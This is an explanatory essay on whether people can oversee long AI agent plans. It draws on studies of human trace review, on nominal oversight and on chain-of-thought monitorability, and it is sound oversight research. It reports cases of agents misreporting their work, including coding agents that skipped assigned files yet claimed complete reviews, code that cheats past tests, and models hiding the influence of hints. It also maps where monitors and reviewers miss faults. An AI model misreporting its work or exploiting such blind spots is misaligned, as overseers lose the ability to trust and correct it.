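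Software comes closer to meeting the conditions. A test suite acts as a checker by comparing the program's outputs with the expected ones, and engineers can run the program in isolation before it affects anything real. The weak point is usually the statement of what the program must do. If an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Adding that the output must contain the same items as the input rules this out, and the engineer could then accept any program that provably meets both requirements, however strange its code. A hospital's booking system has no such two-line specification. Its tests cover only a sample of cases, so altered software can pass them and still do something its owner would reject. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026),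 a blog post on the falling cost of formal proof, points out that engineers can use verification to check whether they built what they wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing.

Suppose the hospital asks an agent to shorten waiting times by reorganising its outpatient clinics. The agent moves staff, ends a lease, signs a contract with a transport company and tells patients about new opening hours. The plan works through its side effects, and the lease will be gone before anyone can measure waiting times. The other conditions also fail. "Shorter waits" is an incomplete statement of the goal, because the agent could meet it by turning away referrals. No checker can tell in advance how staff and patients will respond. The hospital could try the plan in one clinic for three months, which would limit the damage and provide some evidence. But someone would have to decide whether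 that clinic resembles the others, and that depends on why the plan is supposed to work. The same is true of most business strategies and government policies.

AI also performs best on tasks where results can be checked, so people have less need to understand its reasons. After OpenAI's October release, Marcus warned in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the achievement might come from clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain, and might not generalize beyond it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, success in mathematics is a poor reason to trust an agent with the outpatient clinics, where the agent is more likely to be wrong and an auditor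 has no checker.

### Surgeons, engineers and agents

People often trust experts even though none of these conditions holds. A patient lets a surgeon operate without following the surgeon's reasons, and a driver crosses a bridge without reading the engineer's calculations. The patient has no short statement of what counts as a good operation and no automatic way to check for one, and the side effects can be permanent. If this trust is reasonable, it seems an auditor could trust a good enough agent in the same way.

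The usual reply is that people trust surgeons because of their track record, incentives and accountability. A hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients recover. A careless surgeon risks losing their career. After a bad outcome, other surgeons can ask why the operation went as it did and judge the answer. This last point matters most for the premise, because it means the patient relies on a profession whose members do understand the reasons. The auditor of an AI plan is more like the chief of surgery than the patient, because other people rely on the auditor's approval when they act on the plan.

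Agents could in principle have better track records than surgeons, since a developer can run the same model on thousands of similar tasks. If an agent failed on 1% of tasks, independently each time, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row, so 300 straight successes are fair evidence of a failure rate below 1%. But a track record is useful only if someone notices the failures and the next task resembles the earlier ones. The hospital study would probably have been recorded as a success. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a record on hour-long tasks is weak evidence about a plan that would take a person a week. Copies of a model can share a blind spot, so an error that one surgeon would make alone could occur in every hospital using the same agent.

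Incentives and accountability carry over less well. An agent has no licence to lose, and training that rewards work for looking right can encourage plausible but wrong work. The developer and the hospital can face lawsuits, which gives them good reason to test the agent and restrict what it can do. But liability doesn't help the auditor identify which of today's plans contains a bad assumption. The auditor or a qualified colleague still has to examine the reasons, as other surgeons would after an operation.

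A track record can justify trusting some work without a rationale. If an agent has sorted referral letters for a year, and clinics quickly notice and report any misdirected letter, the hospital can reasonably rely on that record. A new 1,000-step study has no comparable record, and its errors may never be found.

### A narrower first premise

The premise is more defensible if it requires an auditor to have the reasons only for each consequential choice that neither a trusted check nor a relevant track record can settle before its effects become hard to undo. The original version required the reasons for the whole plan, which is too much. The auditor may get the reasons for such a choice through a colleague who understands it and is accountable for that judgement.

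Under this version, a mathematician can accept 17 million lines of Lean after examining the statement and the checker, while a manager may need the reasons behind nearly every step of a ten-step reorganisation. In the hospital study, the arithmetic at step 871 needs no rationale because anyone can redo it, but the deletion at step 212 needs one unless the hospital already has a rule that tests for its effect. Longer plans usually contain more choices like this deletion, and nothing distinguishes them from the hundreds of routine steps around them, so the auditor has to find them before asking about the reasons.

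## How human review weakens as plans get longer

The simplest way to find a choice like the deletion at step 212 is to read the whole trace. The second premise of the argument that length defeats oversight is that people without automated help lose track of a plan's rationale as the steps accumulate. In experiments, people miss errors even in short tasks, often while feeling confident. Researchers know much less about the effect of extra length, although arithmetic makes the premise look obvious.

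### Reading time, slips and dependencies

At 250 words a minute, an auditor would need 650 hours to read the roughly 9.75 million words of the 13-million-token research run. That speed is for ordinary prose, and code or tables of numbers take longer. Most of a trace is routine, such as file listings, repeated test results and drafts that the agent later replaced, so an auditor who could safely skip 95% of the text would finish in about 33 hours. But an important line, such as one about removing 200 incomplete records, can look routine enough to skip.

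Suppose the auditor reads every step and judges each one correctly with a probability of 0.999. If the errors are independent, the chance of judging all 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance falls below one half at 693 steps. Wang and colleagues give a similar formula for an agent's own steps but treat it only as a baseline, because errors can depend on each other and an agent can recover from them.

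Reviewers' errors can also be correlated. Nine auditors in ten might judge every step correctly, while the tenth, who has never worked with patient records, misjudges ten steps in 1,000. The average accuracy would still be 0.999 per step, but the chance of a flawless review would then be 90%. Correlation also makes the usual remedy, a second reviewer, less effective. Two independent reviewers would both misjudge a given step only once in a million times, but two people with the same training may well misjudge the same step. The formula also treats every error as equally bad, although querying a harmless step wastes five minutes and accepting step 212 ruins the study.

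The number of possible dependencies between steps grows faster than the number of steps. Ten steps form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and 1,000 steps form 499,500. An auditor who spent ten seconds checking each pair for a connection would need under eight minutes for the short plan and about 1,390 hours for the long one. These figures assume that any step might depend on any other, but most pairs are unrelated. If every step relied on two earlier ones, a 1,000-step plan would have only about 2,000 connections.

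Following one chain of connections is easier than checking every pair. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an error passed through a median of five recorded stages between its origin and its visible symptom. An auditor who doubted the result at step 871 might therefore trace the error back to step 212 fairly quickly, as long as the trace recorded which data each step used. But the auditor would first need a reason to doubt step 871, whose arithmetic is correct. Counting pairs can also understate the work, because some faults involve more than two things. The hospital's false result depended on the deletion, the final comparison and the laboratory results that never reached the main system.

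Doubling the plan to 2,000 steps would double the reading time, cut the chance of a flawless review from 37% to 14% and roughly quadruple the number of pairs of steps. These figures describe the size of the job, but researchers have to observe reviewers to learn how well they do it.

### What people miss in a web agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. The agent's trace contains the plan, screenshots, a line for each action and summaries of groups of actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

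In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task.

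The errors were small. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and one participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them ended up with the right answer. Only two of the 12 realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of those happened to be watching at the right moment. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

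Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct. The full trace was available beside the summary.

| Summary | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
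|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart showed most clearly what the agent had done, but people who used it caught the fewest errors. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. This overreliance is a serious problem for anyone auditing a long plan, because a plan with a reasonable outline can still contain a fatal mistake in one of its steps. A flowchart of the hospital plan, with boxes for gathering the records, cleaning them, fitting a model and writing the report, could look reasonable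 and still hide such a mistake.

The specification instead covers whether the outcome meets each requirement and what the agent assumed. Some participants found it confusing without an account of what happened during the run, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. The comparison is also rough, because each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgements and each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

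For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant lines and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

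The researchers reported their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The difference of 41 seconds is about two thirds of the spread, which was about 62 seconds. After the correction, *g* is −0.65, which is negative because participants were faster with the new interface. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

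| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy is even less encouraging than it looks, because participants accepted as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary trace (11 of 24 in each case, calculated from the published averages). The gain came from the right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface seems to have helped people recognise errors sooner but not recognise more of them, and the people who were fooled became more confident.

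With only 12 participants, these estimates are uncertain, and the intervals for speed and accuracy are consistent with no effect. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Redoing the task is a sensible way to check something small, such as the price of an aquarium ticket, but an auditor can't redo a plan that took an agent a week.

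### Checks that could not expose the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people missed errors even when they looked. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent on six tasks, each requiring a single function. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed a test in another two. In the remaining two, it introduced a "silent defect", which passed the test but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality.

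Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did more than the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but the extra checks helped only if they could reveal the fault. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily show this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants used only generic checks in 23 cases. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but they misread it in five of those.

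Checking a 1,000-step plan involves the same difficulty. An auditor could recalculate the hospital's readmission rates and get 15.6% and 20% every time. The useful check is to compare the deleted patients with those who remained, but an auditor would think to do this only after suspecting the deletion.

The results also show that assuming reviewers' errors are independent can be badly wrong. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. If each reviewer independently had the average 39% chance of fixing a defect, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of two reviewers fixed it. At the hardest task's 8% rate, the same calculation gives 15%, so adding reviewers helps least with the defects that nearly everyone misses.

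Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the hospital, this suggests that a reviewer who understands missing data would be more useful than one who has approved hundreds of agent runs.

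Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If the effect is real, a rare mistake is especially easy to miss in a long plan, because the auditor may have seen hundreds of successful steps since the last failure.

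### The missing experiment on length

Neither study varied how much participants had to review. People missed errors in single functions and in questions that take minutes to answer, so human review can fail even when the material is short. More steps could well make review worse, but these experiments don't establish a rate of decline or a threshold.

They also measured whether people found errors, but the premise is about whether people can follow the agent's reasons. A reviewer may understand why the agent compared annual passes with daily tickets and still miss an invented price, or may spot a wrong total without knowing why the agent produced it.

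Few studies vary plan length directly. A good one would plant the same fault in versions of a plan with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, then ask reviewers to find the fault and explain what the final result depended on. It would test reviewers once with a fixed time limit and once with time in proportion to plan length. If they did worse on longer plans only under the fixed limit, the problem would be too little time, which an organisation could solve by paying for more hours of review. If they did worse even with ample time, that would be much stronger evidence that people lose track of a plan's rationale as steps accumulate.

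Companies have mostly kept their agents' runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on run length, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Most of the teams interviewed for the paper also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

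The survey dates from July to October 2025, so agents may now run for longer between interventions. Teams gave several reasons for stopping their agents early, including the difficulty of the problem, unpredictable planning and slow responses, so the ten-step figure is not a measured limit on human understanding. It does show that many developers who could have let an agent run longer chose to keep a person involved.

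Frequent stops for review don't guarantee that anyone understands the whole plan. If a person approved the hospital plan ten steps at a time, the deletion would fall in the 22nd batch and the false result in the 88th, and each batch would look fine. In the 13-million-token run, the operator sent about one message for every ten tool calls by the lead agent but never directed the research.

### How oversight becomes nominal

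Outside the laboratory, auditors also have work to finish and limited patience. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers who use software agents did little monitoring while the agents ran. They mostly reviewed the work afterwards, or tried to prevent trouble beforehand through instructions and settings. According to Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on that study, developers also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

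Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe what more careful review involves. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on versus off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group.

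By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed. The final numbers fell within the permitted range, so the agent would have passed a check of its output alone. The scientists found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the result. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

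Human review succeeded here, but under favourable conditions. The scientists had designed the task, knew the right method and were looking for failures as part of their research. An auditor of a long plan may be seeing the method for the first time. There can also be a lot to read, even when the question is simple. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from east to west. The log came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading.

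Passi and Singh argue that someone can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and have enough control to change its course in time. They call oversight nominal when a person has a pause button or an approval prompt but these conditions aren't met. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they get the wrong information or arrive after the damage. The hospital manager who signs the report at step 1,000 has the authority to reject it, but the report gives them no reason to.

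Organisations can easily let this happen, because adding a confirmation prompt takes less work than designing a usable account of what an agent did, and reviewing every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Passi and Singh warn that the user then becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing agents may itself make people worse at it. Someone who answers one approval request after another stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. Over a longer period, people who delegate a task get less practice at it and become less able to recognise when an agent has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is for its rare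 failures.

Training could make matters worse. If developers reward agents for plans that users approve, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, agents will learn to produce such plans. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not demonstrate it. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence about declining skills comes from other automated systems, essay writing with chatbots and users' self-reports. Passi co-wrote this paper, the Data & Society report and the study of developers, so the agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

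People might adapt to reviewing long plans, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise in the middle of a changing plan. The coding experiment gives some evidence that people can adapt. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. Some of this improvement may reflect practice with the tasks, and participants' confidence matched their results about as poorly as before. More importantly, real auditors rarely get that kind of feedback. The hospital manager who approves the false result may never learn that it was false.

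### How managers oversee work they cannot read

Managers have never read everything either. The director of a large construction project approves years of work by thousands of people on the basis of short reports from deputies, who rely on reports from supervisors who have seen the work. Governments and airlines run in much the same way. If summaries and hierarchy can make a five-year project manageable, they should easily do the same for a 1,000-step plan, without anyone having to spend 650 hours reading it.

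This objection refutes the simplest version of the premise, that oversight fails once one person can't read the whole plan. The director doesn't have to consider 499,500 pairs of steps because other people handle nearly all the connections. Whether the same arrangement can work for an agent depends on what its summaries keep and what supports them.

Ryo's laboratory had a summary that worked well. In a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't do this, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot let an expert check a long chain of processing at a glance. It worked because Ryo knew in advance what a correct result looked like and because many different errors would disrupt the pattern.

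The same plot would not reveal another fault that Ryo described. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. A summary can reveal only the faults that would change it. A budget report, for example, shows overspending well but is bad at showing that the builders used the wrong concrete.

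Suppose that instead of "data cleaned," the hospital agent wrote in its summary that it had excluded 200 records for missing fields, 100 from each group. This is accurate and more informative, but it makes the problem harder to see, because equal numbers suggest that the exclusions were balanced. In fact, 60 of the excluded treated patients were readmitted, compared with 20 of the excluded untreated patients. An agent that deleted the records because it assumed the gaps were clerical would have no reason to mention this difference.

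A summary can also turn a doubt into a false assurance. Wang and colleagues note that if "not checked" becomes "verified" in an agent's summary, every later reader inherits the error. They cite a test in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The design of the interface in the third Microsoft study had a similar weakness. If the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks may have contributed to people's misplaced confidence.

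One way human managers protect themselves against bad summaries is to hear about the same work from people who don't depend on one another, such as an engineer, an accountant and a safety inspector. An agent and its sub-agents may run on the same model and read the same files, so their agreement can be weak evidence. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Agents arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while those in a flat arrangement completed 53%, because the right information could arrive by another route. The experiment didn't involve people, but a director who hears everything through one deputy has the same weakness.

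Managers also rely on people at lower levels who understand the details. Scientific papers often say only that the researchers "cleaned the data", which Passi and Singh note can hide important decisions about what to exclude. Readers can accept the phrase partly because the researchers had to meet their field's standards and can answer questions about what they did. Passi and Singh also discuss a proposal by the executives Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha that AI coordinate organisations, reducing the need for human managers. A company that followed it would remove the people who make the comparison with management persuasive.

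Passi and Singh recommend that organisations build oversight at several levels, with controls for individual users, review within teams, and organisation-wide audits. This would recreate some of the protection that a human hierarchy provides, but people at each level would still need something to examine. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that in a very large codebase neither the agent nor the reviewer looks at all the code, so the reviewer will lack the evidence they need unless the surrounding system records it. A reviewer at the hospital would also lack evidence if nobody kept the 200 deleted records.

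A manager with doubts can also ask the person who did the work. An analyst who had cleaned the hospital's records by hand could explain why she thought the gaps were clerical, and might remember that one ward's laboratory results were often missing. The auditor can ask the agent the same question, or look up what it wrote at step 212, but the usefulness of the answer depends on whether the reasons the agent gives are the ones that influenced what it did.

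## What readable reasoning reveals about why a step was taken

The third premise of the argument that length defeats oversight is that an agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain why it took a step. Readers are bad at telling which steps in a chain of thought (CoT) decided the outcome, and customers of the largest AI companies don't receive the original CoT at all. The CoT does seem to have an advantage over a human analyst's explanation, because it dates from the moment of the decision, while the analyst has to remember why she dropped 200 records. There are also good theoretical reasons to expect hard reasoning to appear in the CoT, and automated monitors extract a lot of information from it.

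### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard case for relying on written reasoning. It is a position paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its argument is based on the workings of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

A transformer produces text one token at a time. For each token, it runs a calculation up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones, so a result from layer 40 can feed layer 41 but not layer 10. A result can reach lower layers only through the text. The model picks a token at the top of the stack, and the next calculation starts from the bottom with that token included. Written tokens therefore act as working memory, and any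 chain of reasoning with more successive stages than the stack can hold has to pass through them.

The limit applies to steps that must happen in sequence, however much work the model does in parallel. In principle, a transformer could add 1,000 numbers without writing anything down, by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on for ten rounds. But if it has to scramble a number by some complicated rule, scramble the result, and repeat this 1,000 times, each round needs the previous answer. Unless the rule has a shortcut, the model has to go through all 1,000 rounds and write down some of the results on the way.

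Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do between one readable token and the next. Counting layers would be a crude measure, since one layer can do much more than another. The Google DeepMind researchers instead break the calculation into a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, and find the longest path, in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so they take the shallowest:

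depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant table with the answer to every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit. Nobody can check every possible circuit to find the shallowest, but the depth of any circuit that works is an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662, and doubling the text would add only 20. Writing out a thousand tokens of reasoning would allow up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence, because the count restarts with each token.

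These are tiny arithmetic operations, so the bound doesn't measure how much human-like reasoning fits between two tokens. But complexity theory suggests that planning is hard to fit there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard mathematical version of planning.

The limit still seems to hold for current models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a closely related measure has grown slowly across open models in recent years. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that pass hidden states back into the model without turning them into words could raise the limit enormously. A low depth also doesn't guarantee readable text, because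 Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned it from human material, even if later training has made the chain of thought illegible.

### Reasoning a task needs and text that accompanies it

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the necessity to think out loud and the propensity to do so. On a hard enough task, the model can't succeed without writing down some of its reasoning. On an easier one, it may write some down even though it could have made the same decision without doing so. The argument about layers covers only hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from each.

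Even on hard tasks, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text. A chain of thought could therefore contain the innocent part of a calculation and omit the incriminating part. A model could also use words with private meanings, although models learn to write by imitating people and mostly use words as people do.

The deletion at step 212 of the hospital plan takes very little reasoning. Reconciling records from several systems is long, intricate work, and the agent would have to write much of it down. By contrast, analysts and language models habitually drop rows with missing fields, and a model can produce the command almost immediately. The text must include whatever later steps need, but those steps use only the shortened table, which a one-line command can create. The agent can leave unstated its assumption that the gaps were clerical, because no later calculation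 needs it written out.

The argument is therefore most reassuring about elaborate schemes and difficult analyses, and least reassuring about quick, conventional choices like the one that ruined the hospital study. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. For easy choices, an auditor has to hope that the agent tends to explain itself.

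### What monitors learn from the text

Early experiments suggested that models had only a weak tendency to state what influenced their answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to questions, such as a statement that an expert thought the answer was B. Models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

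A hint makes a question easy, however, because the model can copy the answer instead of working it out in writing. These experiments therefore show how little a CoT may reveal when the model doesn't need it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

OpenAI's researchers built hints into a much larger set of tests for their paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The company's own account, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They fall into three types:

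- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the CoT why the agent's behaviour changed.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- **Outcome-property tests** use outputs with a property that researchers can measure separately, such as whether code cheats its way past a test. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

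Intervention tests have to account for answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model picks B in 9 of 30 runs without a hint and in 24 of 30 with one. It would probably have picked B about nine times in the second set without the hint, so the hint accounts for only about 15 of the 24. A fair test shouldn't require the monitor to find the hint's influence in the other nine or so.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and tended to be easier when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot a model adjusting its moral judgements to please the user. This fits the argument about necessity, since agreeing with someone takes little reasoning.

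OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match the ability of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A hospital might well accept the extra computation for an analysis that affects patients.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later fixed a flaw in the intervention tests. The original method kept every question on which the intervention appeared to have an effect. But a hint that does nothing will appear to work about half the time by chance, and the monitor was then penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. The new method uses 18 of each set of 30 runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to score the monitor. One test had seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training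 run, but after the correction, too few real cases remained in that part of the run to report a score.

These tests count against a strong version of the third premise, that written reasoning is useless. They are less reassuring for the auditor of a long plan. In the tests, the monitor checks for something specific, such as whether a hint changed an answer, but the hospital's auditor doesn't know that missing data is the problem. OpenAI warns that each evaluation covers a single aspect of reasoning and that the results may not carry over to real use.

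In OpenAI's experiments, after a model had answered, researchers also asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This made the model easier to monitor, especially when its original reasoning was brief. But monitors gained less when they saw only the reply and not the new CoT that preceded it, and an auditor who questions an agent usually sees only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in the reasoning behind those answers.

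### Longer reasoning and longer plans

OpenAI found that a model's reasoning is easier to monitor when the model writes more about a given task. This need not conflict with the premise that people lose a plan's rationale as the steps accumulate, because the additional text gives a reader more evidence about the same decision rather than more decisions to read about.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and writes 100 words about each. At 250 words a minute, an auditor can read everything in just under seven hours. If the agent writes 1,000 words about each decision, the auditor can judge any one of them better, but reading them all takes about 67 hours. If only 20 of the decisions matter and the auditor knows which ones, the full reasoning behind them takes 80 minutes to read.

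Long reasoning therefore greatly helps an auditor who can pick out the decisions that matter. Du and colleagues tested whether the text itself shows which decisions those are.

### Which steps decided the answer

In one chain of thought on a competition geometry problem, the model checked its work twice. At step 220 it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and at step 305 that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Nothing in the wording suggests that one check mattered more, but the first had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

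Du and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let *s* be the question and everything the model has written so far, and let *a* be the next step. *V*(*s*) is the chance that the model reaches its eventual answer when it continues from *s*. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the chance when it continues after also writing *a*. The step's advantage is the difference:

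*A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*)

The check at step 305 has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42, while the one at step 220 has an advantage of zero. A negative advantage would mean the step made the eventual answer less likely.

To estimate these chances, the researchers cut the text off just before a step, have the model continue it 50 times, and count how many continuations reach the same answer. They then repeat this from just after the step. A chance of 52% would mean 26 of the 50 continuations reached that answer, and 94% would mean 47 did.

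Comparing two sets of 50 would reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more in the worst case. Du and colleagues therefore look for points where the chance shifts and stays shifted over the following steps, which lets them pool many sets of 50. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the total in the main test on the smallest model.

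The researchers then asked four language models to judge, from the text alone, how much each step mattered. Larger models generally did better, but the best one scored only about a ninth of the achievable maximum. That maximum is below 100% because the list of consequential steps is an estimate. The researchers found the maximum by checking how well half of the continuations predicted the result from the other half.

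Training models specifically for this task worked better. The table shows how often these trained critics were right about the 0.5% of steps they rated most important. The ranges cover critics of different sizes.

| Final answer | Problems | Critics' picks that were consequential | Achievable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | From the same sets as the training problems | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Wrong | From a new set | 55–72% | 61–62% |
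| Right | From the same sets as the training problems | 8–16% | 72% |
| Right | From a new set | 18–29% | 56% |

In a text of 1,000 steps, the critic's top 0.5% would be five steps. About three of those would be consequential if the answer was wrong and the problem was of a familiar kind, but usually at most one would be if the answer was right.

Du and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference. Models often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end, so a critic could do well just by flagging the final answer. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the insight that makes a solution work. Or the text of a correct solution may contain little information about which steps changed its chances of success. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which is some evidence for the last explanation.

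A critic could get credit on the hospital plan by flagging step 871, where the agent reports the false effect, without pointing to the deletion. So this plan may not be the easier case, even though it ends in a wrong answer.

Du and colleagues also used advantage to re-examine the hint experiments. They gave a small reasoning model 100 moral questions, with and without a hint. The hint raised the share of answers that matched it from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most of the hinted responses, the model had apparently settled on its answer before it wrote its reasoning, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint did not change the answer.

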